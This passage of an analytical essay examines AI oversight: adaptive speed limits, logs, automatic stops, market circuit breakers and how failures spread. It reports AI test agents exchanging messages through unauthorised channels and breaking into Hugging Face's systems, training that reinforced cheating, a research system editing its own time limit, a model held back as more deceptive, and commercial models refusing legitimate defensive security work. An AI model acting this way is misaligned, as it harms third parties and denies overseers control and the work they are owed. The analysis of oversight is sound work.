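A limit also needs a rule for when to relax it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), by two economists at MIT, starts from the fact that society learns about a technology in two ways. It learns by doing, because wider use reveals problems, and by waiting, because researchers keep working and slow side effects become visible even if use stays the same. Wider use risks committing society to something dangerous, while waiting postpones the benefits.

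Earlier economists had modelled these kinds of learning separately, with Gans modelling learning from use and Acemoglu and Lensman modelling learning as time passes. Acemoglu and Lensman favour gradual adoption. They also find that if the possible damage grows with the technology's power, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because more is lost if problems are discovered late.

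These assumptions lead to very different results for Gans's planner, who cannot reverse the adoption of AI and thinks there is a 40% chance that it is harmful. If the planner can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it, the planner never adopts it and gains nothing. If one period of waiting reveals the truth, the planner waits, adopts AI only if it turns out to be safe, and expects to gain 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54.

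Koh and Sanguanmoo model both kinds of learning and add a conflict of interest. The developer decides how far to expand and wants to expand further than society would, because it ignores some of the harm or keeps an unusually large share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator, which cannot tell how much more. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information.

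Their first theorem is that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer might know and however eager it is. The developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no policy can beat the regulator steering the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The cap guarantees as much because it leaves the developer free only to go slower. If a developer that is more eager than society still holds back, it has a good reason, and society gains from its caution.

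The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to the policy. Other policies can offer the same guarantee at first. For example, a regulator could pay the developer to go up to the limit, but would later want to withdraw the payment, since the regulator is better off if a worried developer stops early. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only policy that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to change it.

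In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo studied a simpler case, in which the developer learns only by developing. The best policy there was a fixed fee and a hard quota, with no further tax below the quota. They argue that a hard limit is needed because of what they call weak optimism, in which a developer expands, sees no disaster, grows slightly more confident and expands again. At each step, the developer is confident enough to justify expanding by its own standards but not by society's. A tax on each unit of expansion does not reliably stop this, and in the worst case the loss to society is unbounded. A week without visible errors in a staged rollout can mislead a developer about rare faults in the same way. In the 2026 paper, by contrast, the cap can rise as time passes, even if the developer has not expanded.

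Both papers assume that nobody can undo an expansion. This is reasonable for knowledge and for open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall. It fits less well when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can return to an earlier version, as it did in the refund case. Waiting is worth less when a mistake does harm only until it is reversed. The papers also model a single developer, so they leave out the fear that a rival will expand instead.

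### The limits proposed in 2026

That fear has shaped what AI companies proposed in 2026, after some had begun to hold back their own models. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model follows human intentions. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public waited only weeks for a better-tested system. However, the episode supports limits only for faults that tests can detect, and OpenAI alone judged whether the model passed.

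On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed that developers across the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI might escape control, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate safeguards at each capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

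OpenAI wants shared standards partly because acting cautiously alone can put a company at a competitive disadvantage. It says that it weakened its competitive position in September by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models, without knowing whether other companies were following comparable rules. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring risk assessments and independent tests. The Decoder reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier asked for an international body that could slow the most advanced development if necessary.

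These proposals resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap, except that developers would agree on the limits among themselves. In the economists' model, the regulator sets the cap because the developer is too eager to expand, and a standard written by developers would not solve that problem. The proposals also limit how capable a model is, while Nagaraj and Lee's theorems concern what agents may do and how many of them depend on the same model. No threshold for superintelligence would have prevented the refund error.

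OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4. In general, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next.

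Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects a limit based on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model a much better agent without improving its ability to predict text, so a company close to its limit could keep adding the abilities that worry people most. This is a serious objection to perplexity as a measure, but not to limits in general. Limits on permissions, such as who may give an agent access to a payment system, do not depend on measuring a model's intelligence.

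### What limits cost, and what their authors do not know

The most obvious objection to limiting exposure is that it keeps useful systems from people who need them. Altman and Brockman themselves write that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases. Koh and Sanguanmoo call delaying technology forever "a different kind of tragedy".

Supporters of limits can reply by comparing the costs. Suppose a regulator keeps an AI agent out of hospitals for a year and so gives up benefits worth $100 million. The agent may have a fault that would do $5 billion of irreversible damage, and a year of testing has an even chance of finding it. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 4%. If testing has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the fault, the threshold rises to 20%. The value of a limit therefore depends heavily on what people do while it is in force, because a pause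 without any investigation gives up the benefits and only delays the fault by a year.

Some critics of limits object, more fundamentally, that regulators must set them before anyone knows where the danger lies. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo give the example of a 2023 call by a group of public figures to pause training of the largest models. They write that, in hindsight, the call was premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued expansion had taught people a great deal.

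A regulator can limit the damage from a fault without foreseeing the fault. Banks use reverse stress tests, which start from the bank's collapse and work backwards to what could cause it, and Nagaraj and Lee recommend the same method for agents. A hospital can identify which actions could kill a patient and prevent the agent from taking them, without guessing why it might. This also partly addresses the difficulty with OpenAI's exception for irremediable dangers, which requires someone to think of the danger first. The method works less well for Christiano's scenario, where the harm comes from millions of individually harmless decisions to rely on AI.

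The second reply is that uncertainty is also a reason not to release systems rapidly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, while keeping those systems aligned. A developer that admits this uncertainty about its own plans has little basis for objecting that regulators are uncertain.

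The objection still partly applies to the adaptive cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo guarantee only the best cap given what the regulator knows, so a poorly informed regulator may set one that is far too tight or far too loose. As things stand, a regulator would get most of its information about a model from the company that wants to release it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

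## The case for faster and more independent oversight

A regulator that learns about an AI system mainly from the company selling it will struggle to set good limits and get errors corrected. People who want to rebuild oversight start from this problem. They think audits, incident reports and public scrutiny could still work if they were faster and more independent.

One weakness is that oversight is slow. Across the 4,000 shops, the refund model wrongly refused a customer every 22 seconds, but the message about these refusals took 16 days to reach an engineer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for cases where agents act faster than the people responsible for them can check. It recommends relying more on automatic guardrails, because hiring cannot keep up with the agents.

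The other weakness is that the company under scrutiny holds the evidence and chooses what to disclose. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the example of a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway. Tesla's first statement said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged. Unlike that statement, the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of carmakers, showed what Tesla had to change. The board found that Tesla's design let drivers rely on the automation too much and that the system could not have identified a crossing truck.

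Making oversight faster without making it more independent, or the reverse, achieves little. A company that monitors its systems instantly can still withhold the results, and an independent investigator who arrives a year later can only explain the damage after it has happened.

### What an overseer needs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), gave a general reason why overseers fall behind. According to his law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), if *D* different disturbances can occur, the overseer has *R* responses, and any one response leads to a different result for each disturbance, then the number of possible results is at least *D*/*R*. In that case, an overseer with three responses to 12 kinds of fault must accept at least four different results, at most one of which is the result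 it wanted.

A shop that can only run all its agents or stop them all has two responses to a fault, as does a regulator that can only approve or ban a product. Having few responses is less limiting than it sounds, because one response often works for many faults. A rollback, for example, removes every fault that an update introduced, even if the engineer doesn't know how many there were.

Ashby also showed that the information an overseer can receive about a system limits how well it can control that system. A yearly audit that ends in a pass or a fail gives a regulator only enough information to choose between two responses, however many powers the law grants it.

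The American engineer Nancy Leveson built a theory of accidents on the idea of control. In her account, safety depends on people at each level, from lawmakers down to machine operators, enforcing limits on the level below and getting feedback from it. An accident can happen when every part works as its designers intended, if nobody enforces the right limits. Dobbe applies this to AI and lists four things that a controller must have:

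- a goal, including the limits it must enforce
- a way to act on the system
- a way to observe the system's state
- a model of how the system behaves

In the refund case, the supervisor knew the returns policy and saw the mistaken refusal, but could not change the model and did not know how it counted the days. The developer could change the model but could not see the refusals. Together they met all four conditions.

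Dobbe's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after using an automated system to classify risk. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the system had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family. If it had, its designers could have ruled out penalties that families had no proper chance to appeal.

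The theory also gives a reason for independent oversight. Dobbe draws on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to let their defences weaken. A company that monitors itself is under that pressure. But Dobbe warns that AI systems are so flexible that it is hard to specify what they should and should not do. Leveson's method is therefore easier to apply to a refund agent than to a general assistant that people use for many different tasks.

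### Where information gets lost

The refund case has four levels of control. The regulator writes consumer rules, the developer trains the model and sets conditions for its use, the shop writes its returns policy into the agent's settings, and the agent answers customers. Reports of an error have to pass back up through the same levels, and they lose detail at every step.

The reason for the agent's decision doesn't reach the shop. The shop's records show a polite refusal and a closed request, but perhaps not that the agent counted the days from the order date. If several agents share the work, the records may be in different places, and nobody has the whole sequence.

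The supervisor's message to the developer describes one customer, so it doesn't show how widespread the error is. The support desk also can't easily distinguish it from complaints caused by a shop's own settings.

The developer decides which faults are worth reporting to the regulator. It may reasonably think that a fault of $40 per customer is too small to report, even though the total across 64,000 customers is about $2.6 million.

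Information also gets lost on its way from developers to the businesses that use their models. The developer released the update without telling the shops that the model might now count days differently, so no shop had a reason to check for a change.

Four designs aim to repair different parts of this loop.

| Design | Who runs it | What sets it off | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and activity logs | Deployers keep the logs, and a shared registry issues the identifiers | Every action an agent takes | Storage, and exposure of customers' data |
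| Separate groups of agents | The deployer | Always in place, though a failed test can also isolate a group | Agents can share less work |
| Automatic stops | The deployer, the developer or a shared platform | A measurement that crosses a set limit | Lost service and false alarms |
| Licensed private overseers | Private firms with a government licence | A legal duty on companies to hire one | Fees, and the risk of lenient overseers |

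### Identifiers and activity logs

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) argues that agents need shared technical systems outside the agents, much as the internet relies on HTTPS for secure connections. One purpose of these systems is to connect actions to the agent that took them and to the people responsible for it. An identifier could give the agent's model version, who deployed it and whom to contact, while a log lists what the agent did and when.

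If every refund agent logged its model version, the shops could pool their refusal counts without sharing conversations. Suppose the agents normally refuse 10% of their 200,000 combined daily requests, and the faulty update raises this to 12%. A single shop would go from five to six refusals a day, which nobody would notice. Across all the shops, refusals in the first hour would rise from about 830 to 1,000, while chance would usually move the count by about 27 in either direction. Someone watching the total could report the problem after about 170 wrong refusals instead of 64,000.

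Real refusal rates also vary with the season and the time of day, so the alarm would be less certain than this. It would miss a fault that caused as many wrong approvals as wrong refusals. A criminal running an open-weight model has no reason to attach an honest identifier. Logs don't make oversight more independent if only the company under scrutiny can read them. The audit rights that Passi and Singh call for would address this by letting outsiders see the records after an incident.

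### Keeping faults from passing between agents

Separation means giving each group of agents its own data, passwords and permissions, so that a fault in one group does not spread to the others. For example, a shop might prevent its refund agent from changing prices. Separation limits the harm even when nobody has noticed a fault, but it reduces the benefit of connecting agents.

Agents that have to work together can pass each other fixed forms instead of free text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in a sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office. It books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the departure airport field would have been blank, and the booking agent would have asked for it.

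Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that banks isolate failed AI agents automatically. (This is Advaith Narayanan, not the co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*.) The bank keeps a live inventory of its agents and their dependencies on one another, and only agents that have passed their tests can run. When one fails, the system also blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running.

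That result follows from how Narayanan and Nagaraj wrote the rule, so the simulation mainly shows that the software carries it out. The rule works only for connections listed in the inventory. Agents in the same company can also affect one another through shared documents and calendars, which the inventory may not include. If all 17 agents run on one model, a fault in that model affects them all.

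The inventory partly solves that problem. It checks with the model's provider for new versions, and a change can automatically remove an agent's approval. In the refund case, every shop's agent would have needed new tests before handling another request. Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500 sample runs for the riskiest agents. If a shop tried 500 ordinary refund requests, about ten would produce wrong refusals, though someone would still have to recognise them as wrong. But 4,000 shops would have to test each update or go without their agents until they had.

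### Automatic stops

An automatic stop halts activity when a measurement crosses a set limit, without waiting for a human decision. It can be paired with a human restart, which keeps the system off until a named person has found out what happened. A person makes the restart decision because it is less urgent and more difficult. Like other monitoring, an automatic stop doesn't help against an action that finishes instantly, such as deleting a database.

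The mechanism that stops an agent must be somewhere the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's research system, in which experiments ran past a time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have shortened the experiments.

Choosing the limit is harder. In the refund example, a stop that triggers at 54 hourly refusals above normal would go off about 200 times a year by chance. A stop set at 137 above normal would almost never go off by chance, and would probably still catch the faulty update within the first hour. Signals from real systems are less predictable. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated an alarm for changes in agents' reasoning and found that a common way of setting the limit flagged about 90% of the healthy high-risk agents. A better method removed these false alarms, but a company using the common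 one would have learned to ignore the alarm or stopped most of its high-risk agents.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Stock markets have used automatic stops for years, in conditions much like those that worry people about AI agents. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already falling, dropped another 5% to 6% in minutes and recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The description here follows the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

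The trouble began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a computer program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster.

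This was a failure of what Dobbe calls the model condition. The program worked as though heavy trading meant plenty of buyers, but by 2:45 buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The program sold its contracts in 20 minutes, though the fund group had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

At 2:45:28 a rule in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. In Senate testimony, Duffy (2010) of CME Group, which owns the exchange, said that the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before the halt. No person could have stepped in that quickly. The price rose by more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but prices recovered while the fund group's program was still selling, which it did until about 2:51. The regulators'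 staff concluded that a pause can give people time to reassess and programs time to reset.

The pause applied only to futures. In the market for individual shares, each trading firm set the limits for its own automatic pause. As prices fell, these pauses went off at different moments, and staff had to work out whether the prices on their screens were real. Many firms stopped buying. Procter & Gamble's shares fell 36% before they recovered. Across the market, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed.

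In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC adviser Berman (2010) compares the separate pauses to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits. Everyone can see if they all do the same thing. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets, though it had an interest in the matter as the owner of the exchange whose pause had worked. Similarly, 4,000 deployers of AI agents, each with a different stop, may make matters worse, because each stop sends work to the systems still running when they are under the most strain.

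The crash is also the best evidence for shared logs. The CFTC assembled the records for E-Mini futures, which trade on one exchange, in a few weeks. A dedicated SEC team needed three months to do the same for shares, which trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats. Because the futures records were complete, *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, could later test a popular suspicion about high-frequency traders. It found that the most active of those firms had not changed their trading pattern as prices fell. Berman wanted a single record of every order in the share market and said it would have shortened the investigation by months. Deployers of AI agents, like the share exchanges, have many separate records and no common format.

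### The halts of 24 August 2015

Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a rule for S&P 500 companies that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. In 2012 it approved a more refined version, which prevents trades outside a band around the share's recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

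On the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply again and the new rules set off 1,278 halts. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like company shares. Four in five exchange-traded products never halted. An ordinary day has about 29 halts, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017). The halts did respond to real stress, since Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace those in funds to a surge in trading and a shortage of firms willing to trade.

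But the halts also got in the way of the recovery. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) notes that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. The rules treated a fast recovery the same way as a fast fall. ICI, the fund industry's association, pointed out that some halts came within a minute of trading starting or reopening, so a pause did not always give prices time to settle.

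A different stop failed to go off. The rules halt the whole US market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. That morning the largest fund that follows the index fell by 7.8%, but the official index fell by only 5.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the opening pages of an SEC staff study, says this was probably because many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, and the firm that calculates the index used Friday's closing prices until they did. For about the first ten minutes, the index used to trigger the halt was therefore based partly on prices from three days earlier.

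It took almost 11 months to correct one of the known faults. Many halts came in securities that had not traded at the opening, because the rules based their price bands on a poor estimate. In July 2016 the exchanges switched to the previous day's closing price. The SEC's 2017 memo found that these securities then became less likely to halt. But they spent more time in a state where buying or selling is blocked because the best price on offer lies outside the band. This state can last for hours.

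The stock market's experience therefore supports automatic stops, but it is an easier case than most uses of AI. Share prices are public numbers that change every second, whereas someone would have to invent a measurement to trigger a stop for an AI agent that handles refunds. A five-minute trading pause rarely does serious harm, but a hospital that loses an AI agent at night may have nobody ready to take over. Market pauses also end automatically. Requiring a human to restart AI agents would be safer but slower, and human judgement was the slow part in 2010, since most shares took about 15 minutes to return to normal.

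### Licensed private overseers

An exchange can pause trading because it is separate from the firms that trade on it. An AI developer usually runs its own model and keeps its own logs, and it would set its own limits for when to stop the model. To address this, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments require companies to buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. The government would decide what results it wants, and the regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve them.

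A government might, for instance, require that refund agents wrongly refuse no more than one valid request in 1,000 and that shops repay anyone affected within 30 days. A licensed overseer would then decide whether to use logs, automatic stops, human readers or AI reviewers. AI reviewers help only if they do not make the same mistakes as the agents. The government could withdraw the licence of an overseer that did the job badly. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the staff and expertise to keep up with AI companies, while private firms could invest in better methods and sell them.

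Sharing an overseer also saves money. An overseer that read 150 refund conversations a day, drawn from all 4,000 shops, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong refusal on the first day, and would find three on average. One employee could do this for the whole group, at a tiny cost to each shop. A single shop gets only 50 refund requests a day, so even if it read them all, it would find only one wrong refusal on average.

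One danger is that companies will choose the most lenient overseer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings were far too generous. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to supervise the private regulators, which requires some of the expertise that governments are short of. Supervising them should still be easier than regulating every AI product directly. An official could recheck a random sample of the decisions each overseer had approved and compare the overseers' error rates. The government could also assign overseers to companies, which would remove the incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that the proposal depends on.

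An overseer's independence also depends on how many clients it has. One with thousands of shops as clients can be strict even if it loses a shop as a result. Only a few companies build the leading models, so an overseer that specialised in developers would depend heavily on each client.

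## Do failures spread faster than they are noticed?

An overseer can act on a fault only after noticing it, and the cost of noticing late depends on how the fault spreads.

In a shared-cause failure, such as the faulty refund update, every copy goes wrong at once and harm builds up at a constant rate. The 4,000 shops wrongly refuse 4,000 customers on the first day and another 4,000 on the sixteenth. In a contagious failure, one faulty system passes the fault to others, which pass it on. For example, an agent might write a false instruction into a shared document, and other agents might copy it into their own documents.

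### The arithmetic of delay

If a shared-cause failure harms *r* people a day, it has harmed *rT* people after *T* days, so stopping it in half the time halves the harm. A contagious failure that starts in *N* systems and doubles every *d* hours reaches *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*) systems after *t* hours.

Suppose a failure starts in 1,000 systems and the number affected doubles every six hours. After three days, or 12 doublings, it has reached about 4.1 million systems. If someone stops it after 36 hours, or six doublings, it has reached 64,000. Halving the delay cuts the number of affected systems by a factor of 64.

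Slowing the spread can help just as much. If each doubling took 12 hours, the failure would also reach only 64,000 systems in three days. A company can slow the spread by separating groups of agents, and enough separation ends it before anyone notices the failure. If each affected system passes the fault to 0.8 others on average, the first 1,000 systems affect 800 more, those affect 640, and the total never exceeds 5,000.

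A contagious failure also stops spreading once it has reached every system. If the refund fault had started in one shop and the number of affected shops had doubled every six hours, it would have reached all 4,000 shops after three days. From then on, it would have done as much damage each day as the faulty update.

| Developer stops the fault after | Wrong refusals if all shops get it at once | Wrong refusals if it spreads from one shop |
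|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 6,000 | 23 |
| 3 days | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| 8 days | 32,000 | 21,500 |
| 16 days | 64,000 | 53,500 |

Stopping the contagious fault after a day and a half instead of three days prevents 98% of its wrong refusals, while stopping it after eight days instead of 16 prevents only 60%. Acting quickly therefore helps most at the start, when the fault is also hardest to see. After a day and a half, the 64 shops with the fault together refuse at most 64 extra customers a day. Someone watching total refusals across all 4,000 shops would miss this increase, because chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 134 in either direction.

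### Cascades among linked agents

AI failures with a shared cause have already affected millions of conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a single missing safeguard affected all of those chats. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 also reached its users without spreading from one system to another.

A failure can spread between agents only if they read or respond to one another's work, and who can stop it depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. One organisation may run all the agents and be able to stop every one. Several organisations may share an environment with agreed rules, and each can stop only its own agents. Agents may also meet on the open internet, with no central authority.

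Researchers have described cascades among AI agents in more detail than they have measured them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. In the grid scenario, trading agents copy one another and make prices swing, and agents develop ways of communicating as they interact. Scenarios like these can identify a kind of failure in advance, but they cannot show how often it will happen or how quickly it will spread.

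Simulations can put numbers on how failures spread, but those numbers depend on rules the designers choose. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated bank, the software stopped six agents as a precaution, so we can learn little from this about how far an error would have spread without that rule. Nagaraj and Lee's result about agents that copy one another under stress depends on how strong the copying is, which nobody has measured in a real fleet.

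### When a late response causes the trouble

Besides letting harm build up, a late response might by itself destabilise an otherwise stable system. Itkin (2026) examines this possibility in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*.

Each agent in the model either follows the rules or breaks them for gain. An institution watches the share of rule-breakers, *x*, and punishes them with a probability *p* that rises steeply once the share passes a threshold. The share changes at the rate

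d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)[*a* − *C* · *p*(*x*(*t* − Δ))],

where *a* is the advantage of breaking the rules, *C* is the cost of punishment and Δ is the delay. The institution is always responding to the share of rule-breakers as it stood Δ days earlier.

Without a delay, the share settles at a level *x*\* where the expected punishment cancels the gain, and it returns there after a small disturbance. With a long delay, the institution stays lenient while rule-breaking grows and stays harsh after it has fallen, so the share swings up and down. Itkin proves that the settled level becomes unstable once the delay passes

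Δ꜀ = π / [2*ka* · *x*\*(1 − *x*\*)(1 − *a*/*C*)],

where *k* measures how abruptly the institution switches from lenient to harsh.

Suppose a small group of unpunished rule-breakers grows by about 10% a day (*a* = 0.1), the penalty is twice the gain from rule-breaking, *k* is 10, and the share of rule-breakers settles at 30%. The critical delay is then about 15 days. Doubling *k*, so that the institution switches twice as abruptly, shortens it to about a week. A slow overseer therefore does better to respond gradually. A yearly audit that ends in either a pass or a ban is both slow and abrupt, whereas an automatic stop is just as abrupt but has almost no delay.

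Itkin then simulated a network of 240 agents and compared three kinds of agent. Agents that reacted immediately to the current level of enforcement, without memory, were stable in every run when there was no delay. With a delay of eight steps or more, 96% of their runs ended in what Itkin calls runaway, meaning swings large enough to push the share of rule-breakers past a set level. Runaway never occurred with agents whose behaviour was fixed. With agents that learned from past punishments, it occurred in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps.

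Only about 42% of the learning agents' runs were stable even with no delay, so the result for them is less clear. Delay alone destabilises the agents that react without memory, but this finding depends on the form of the model. Itkin cites earlier work by Iijima on a class of models in which the settled level stays stable however long the delay.

Itkin also calls the equation "a caricature, not a forecast". The agents in the model break rules because doing so is profitable, and stop when punishment makes it unprofitable. The refund agent gains nothing from a wrong refusal and does not respond to enforcement, so it resembles the fixed agents, which were immune. The model is a better fit for the companies that deploy agents, since a company may cut back its checks when it sees that regulators are not punishing anyone.

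### From the first signs to the Hugging Face intrusion

The most detailed record of a detection delay in 2026 comes from OpenAI. In July, agents it was testing for cybersecurity skills left their authorised test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the warning signs back to May.

That month, agents in training began exchanging messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and also found agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were passing messages to one another, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop.

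Late on 4 July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found that agents had gone far beyond their permissions. They took the service offline, closed the weakness they had found and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. On 8 July, agents were reaching the internet again.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July, still not knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI came on 19 July. Investigators connected it to the intrusion on 20 July, told Hugging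 Face and blocked the test. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore took eight days to detect the intrusion, and its alert came six days after the intrusion had ended. But the internal team had seen agents breaking the rules 46 days before the intrusion began, and the responders had seen this 14 days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

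By OpenAI's account, information got lost much as it did in the refund case, but within a single company. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), one of the company's teams had seen the message exchange in May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July response did not know about it or understand what it meant. They repaired the service but did not treat the agents' behaviour as the problem.

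The delay also changed the model. The agents that got out again on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the unauthorised messages and internet access were still possible. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some forms of cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in the tests. A developer that keeps training a model while a fault goes unnoticed may train the fault into the next version, an effect that calculations of how fast failures spread leave out.

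OpenAI already had better monitoring available. It later ran the automatic review system from its public products on records of the incident, which flagged many of the dangerous actions. The tests had run without this system because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do with fewer safeguards. That is a reason not to block a model's actions during a test, but a monitor that only alerted staff would have affected the results much less.

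OpenAI says that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". The decision on 27 June was certainly harder than it looks now, because the responders had to weigh the cost of a pause against a danger of unknown size. But a pause can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. If stopping a test for a day costs $100,000 and a break-in at another company would cost $10 million, stopping makes sense whenever it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the break-in.

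### How the behaviour passed between agents

The intrusion is also a rare case in which the spread of behaviour from one agent to another was measured. OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to study it. They reportedly found that 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and that 700 of those agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The 700 joined over time, and hundreds of them adopted one agent's method within hours.

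If the number had doubled at regular intervals from one agent to 700 over three days, each doubling would have taken about eight hours. This is only a rough guide, because Forlini describes agents joining steadily, which could mean a constant stream rather than repeated doubling. The spread was also limited by the number of agents OpenAI was running, a limit that would not apply on the open internet.

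A delay of hours therefore mattered once the intrusion had begun. It started on a Saturday, and Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company had used AI to pick out the signs of the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers.

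OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review cannot confirm what happened in May and June. The account of those months comes from OpenAI and its advisers. It is unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable, but there may have been other warnings that OpenAI did not recognise or report.

### A false tip that nobody was looking for

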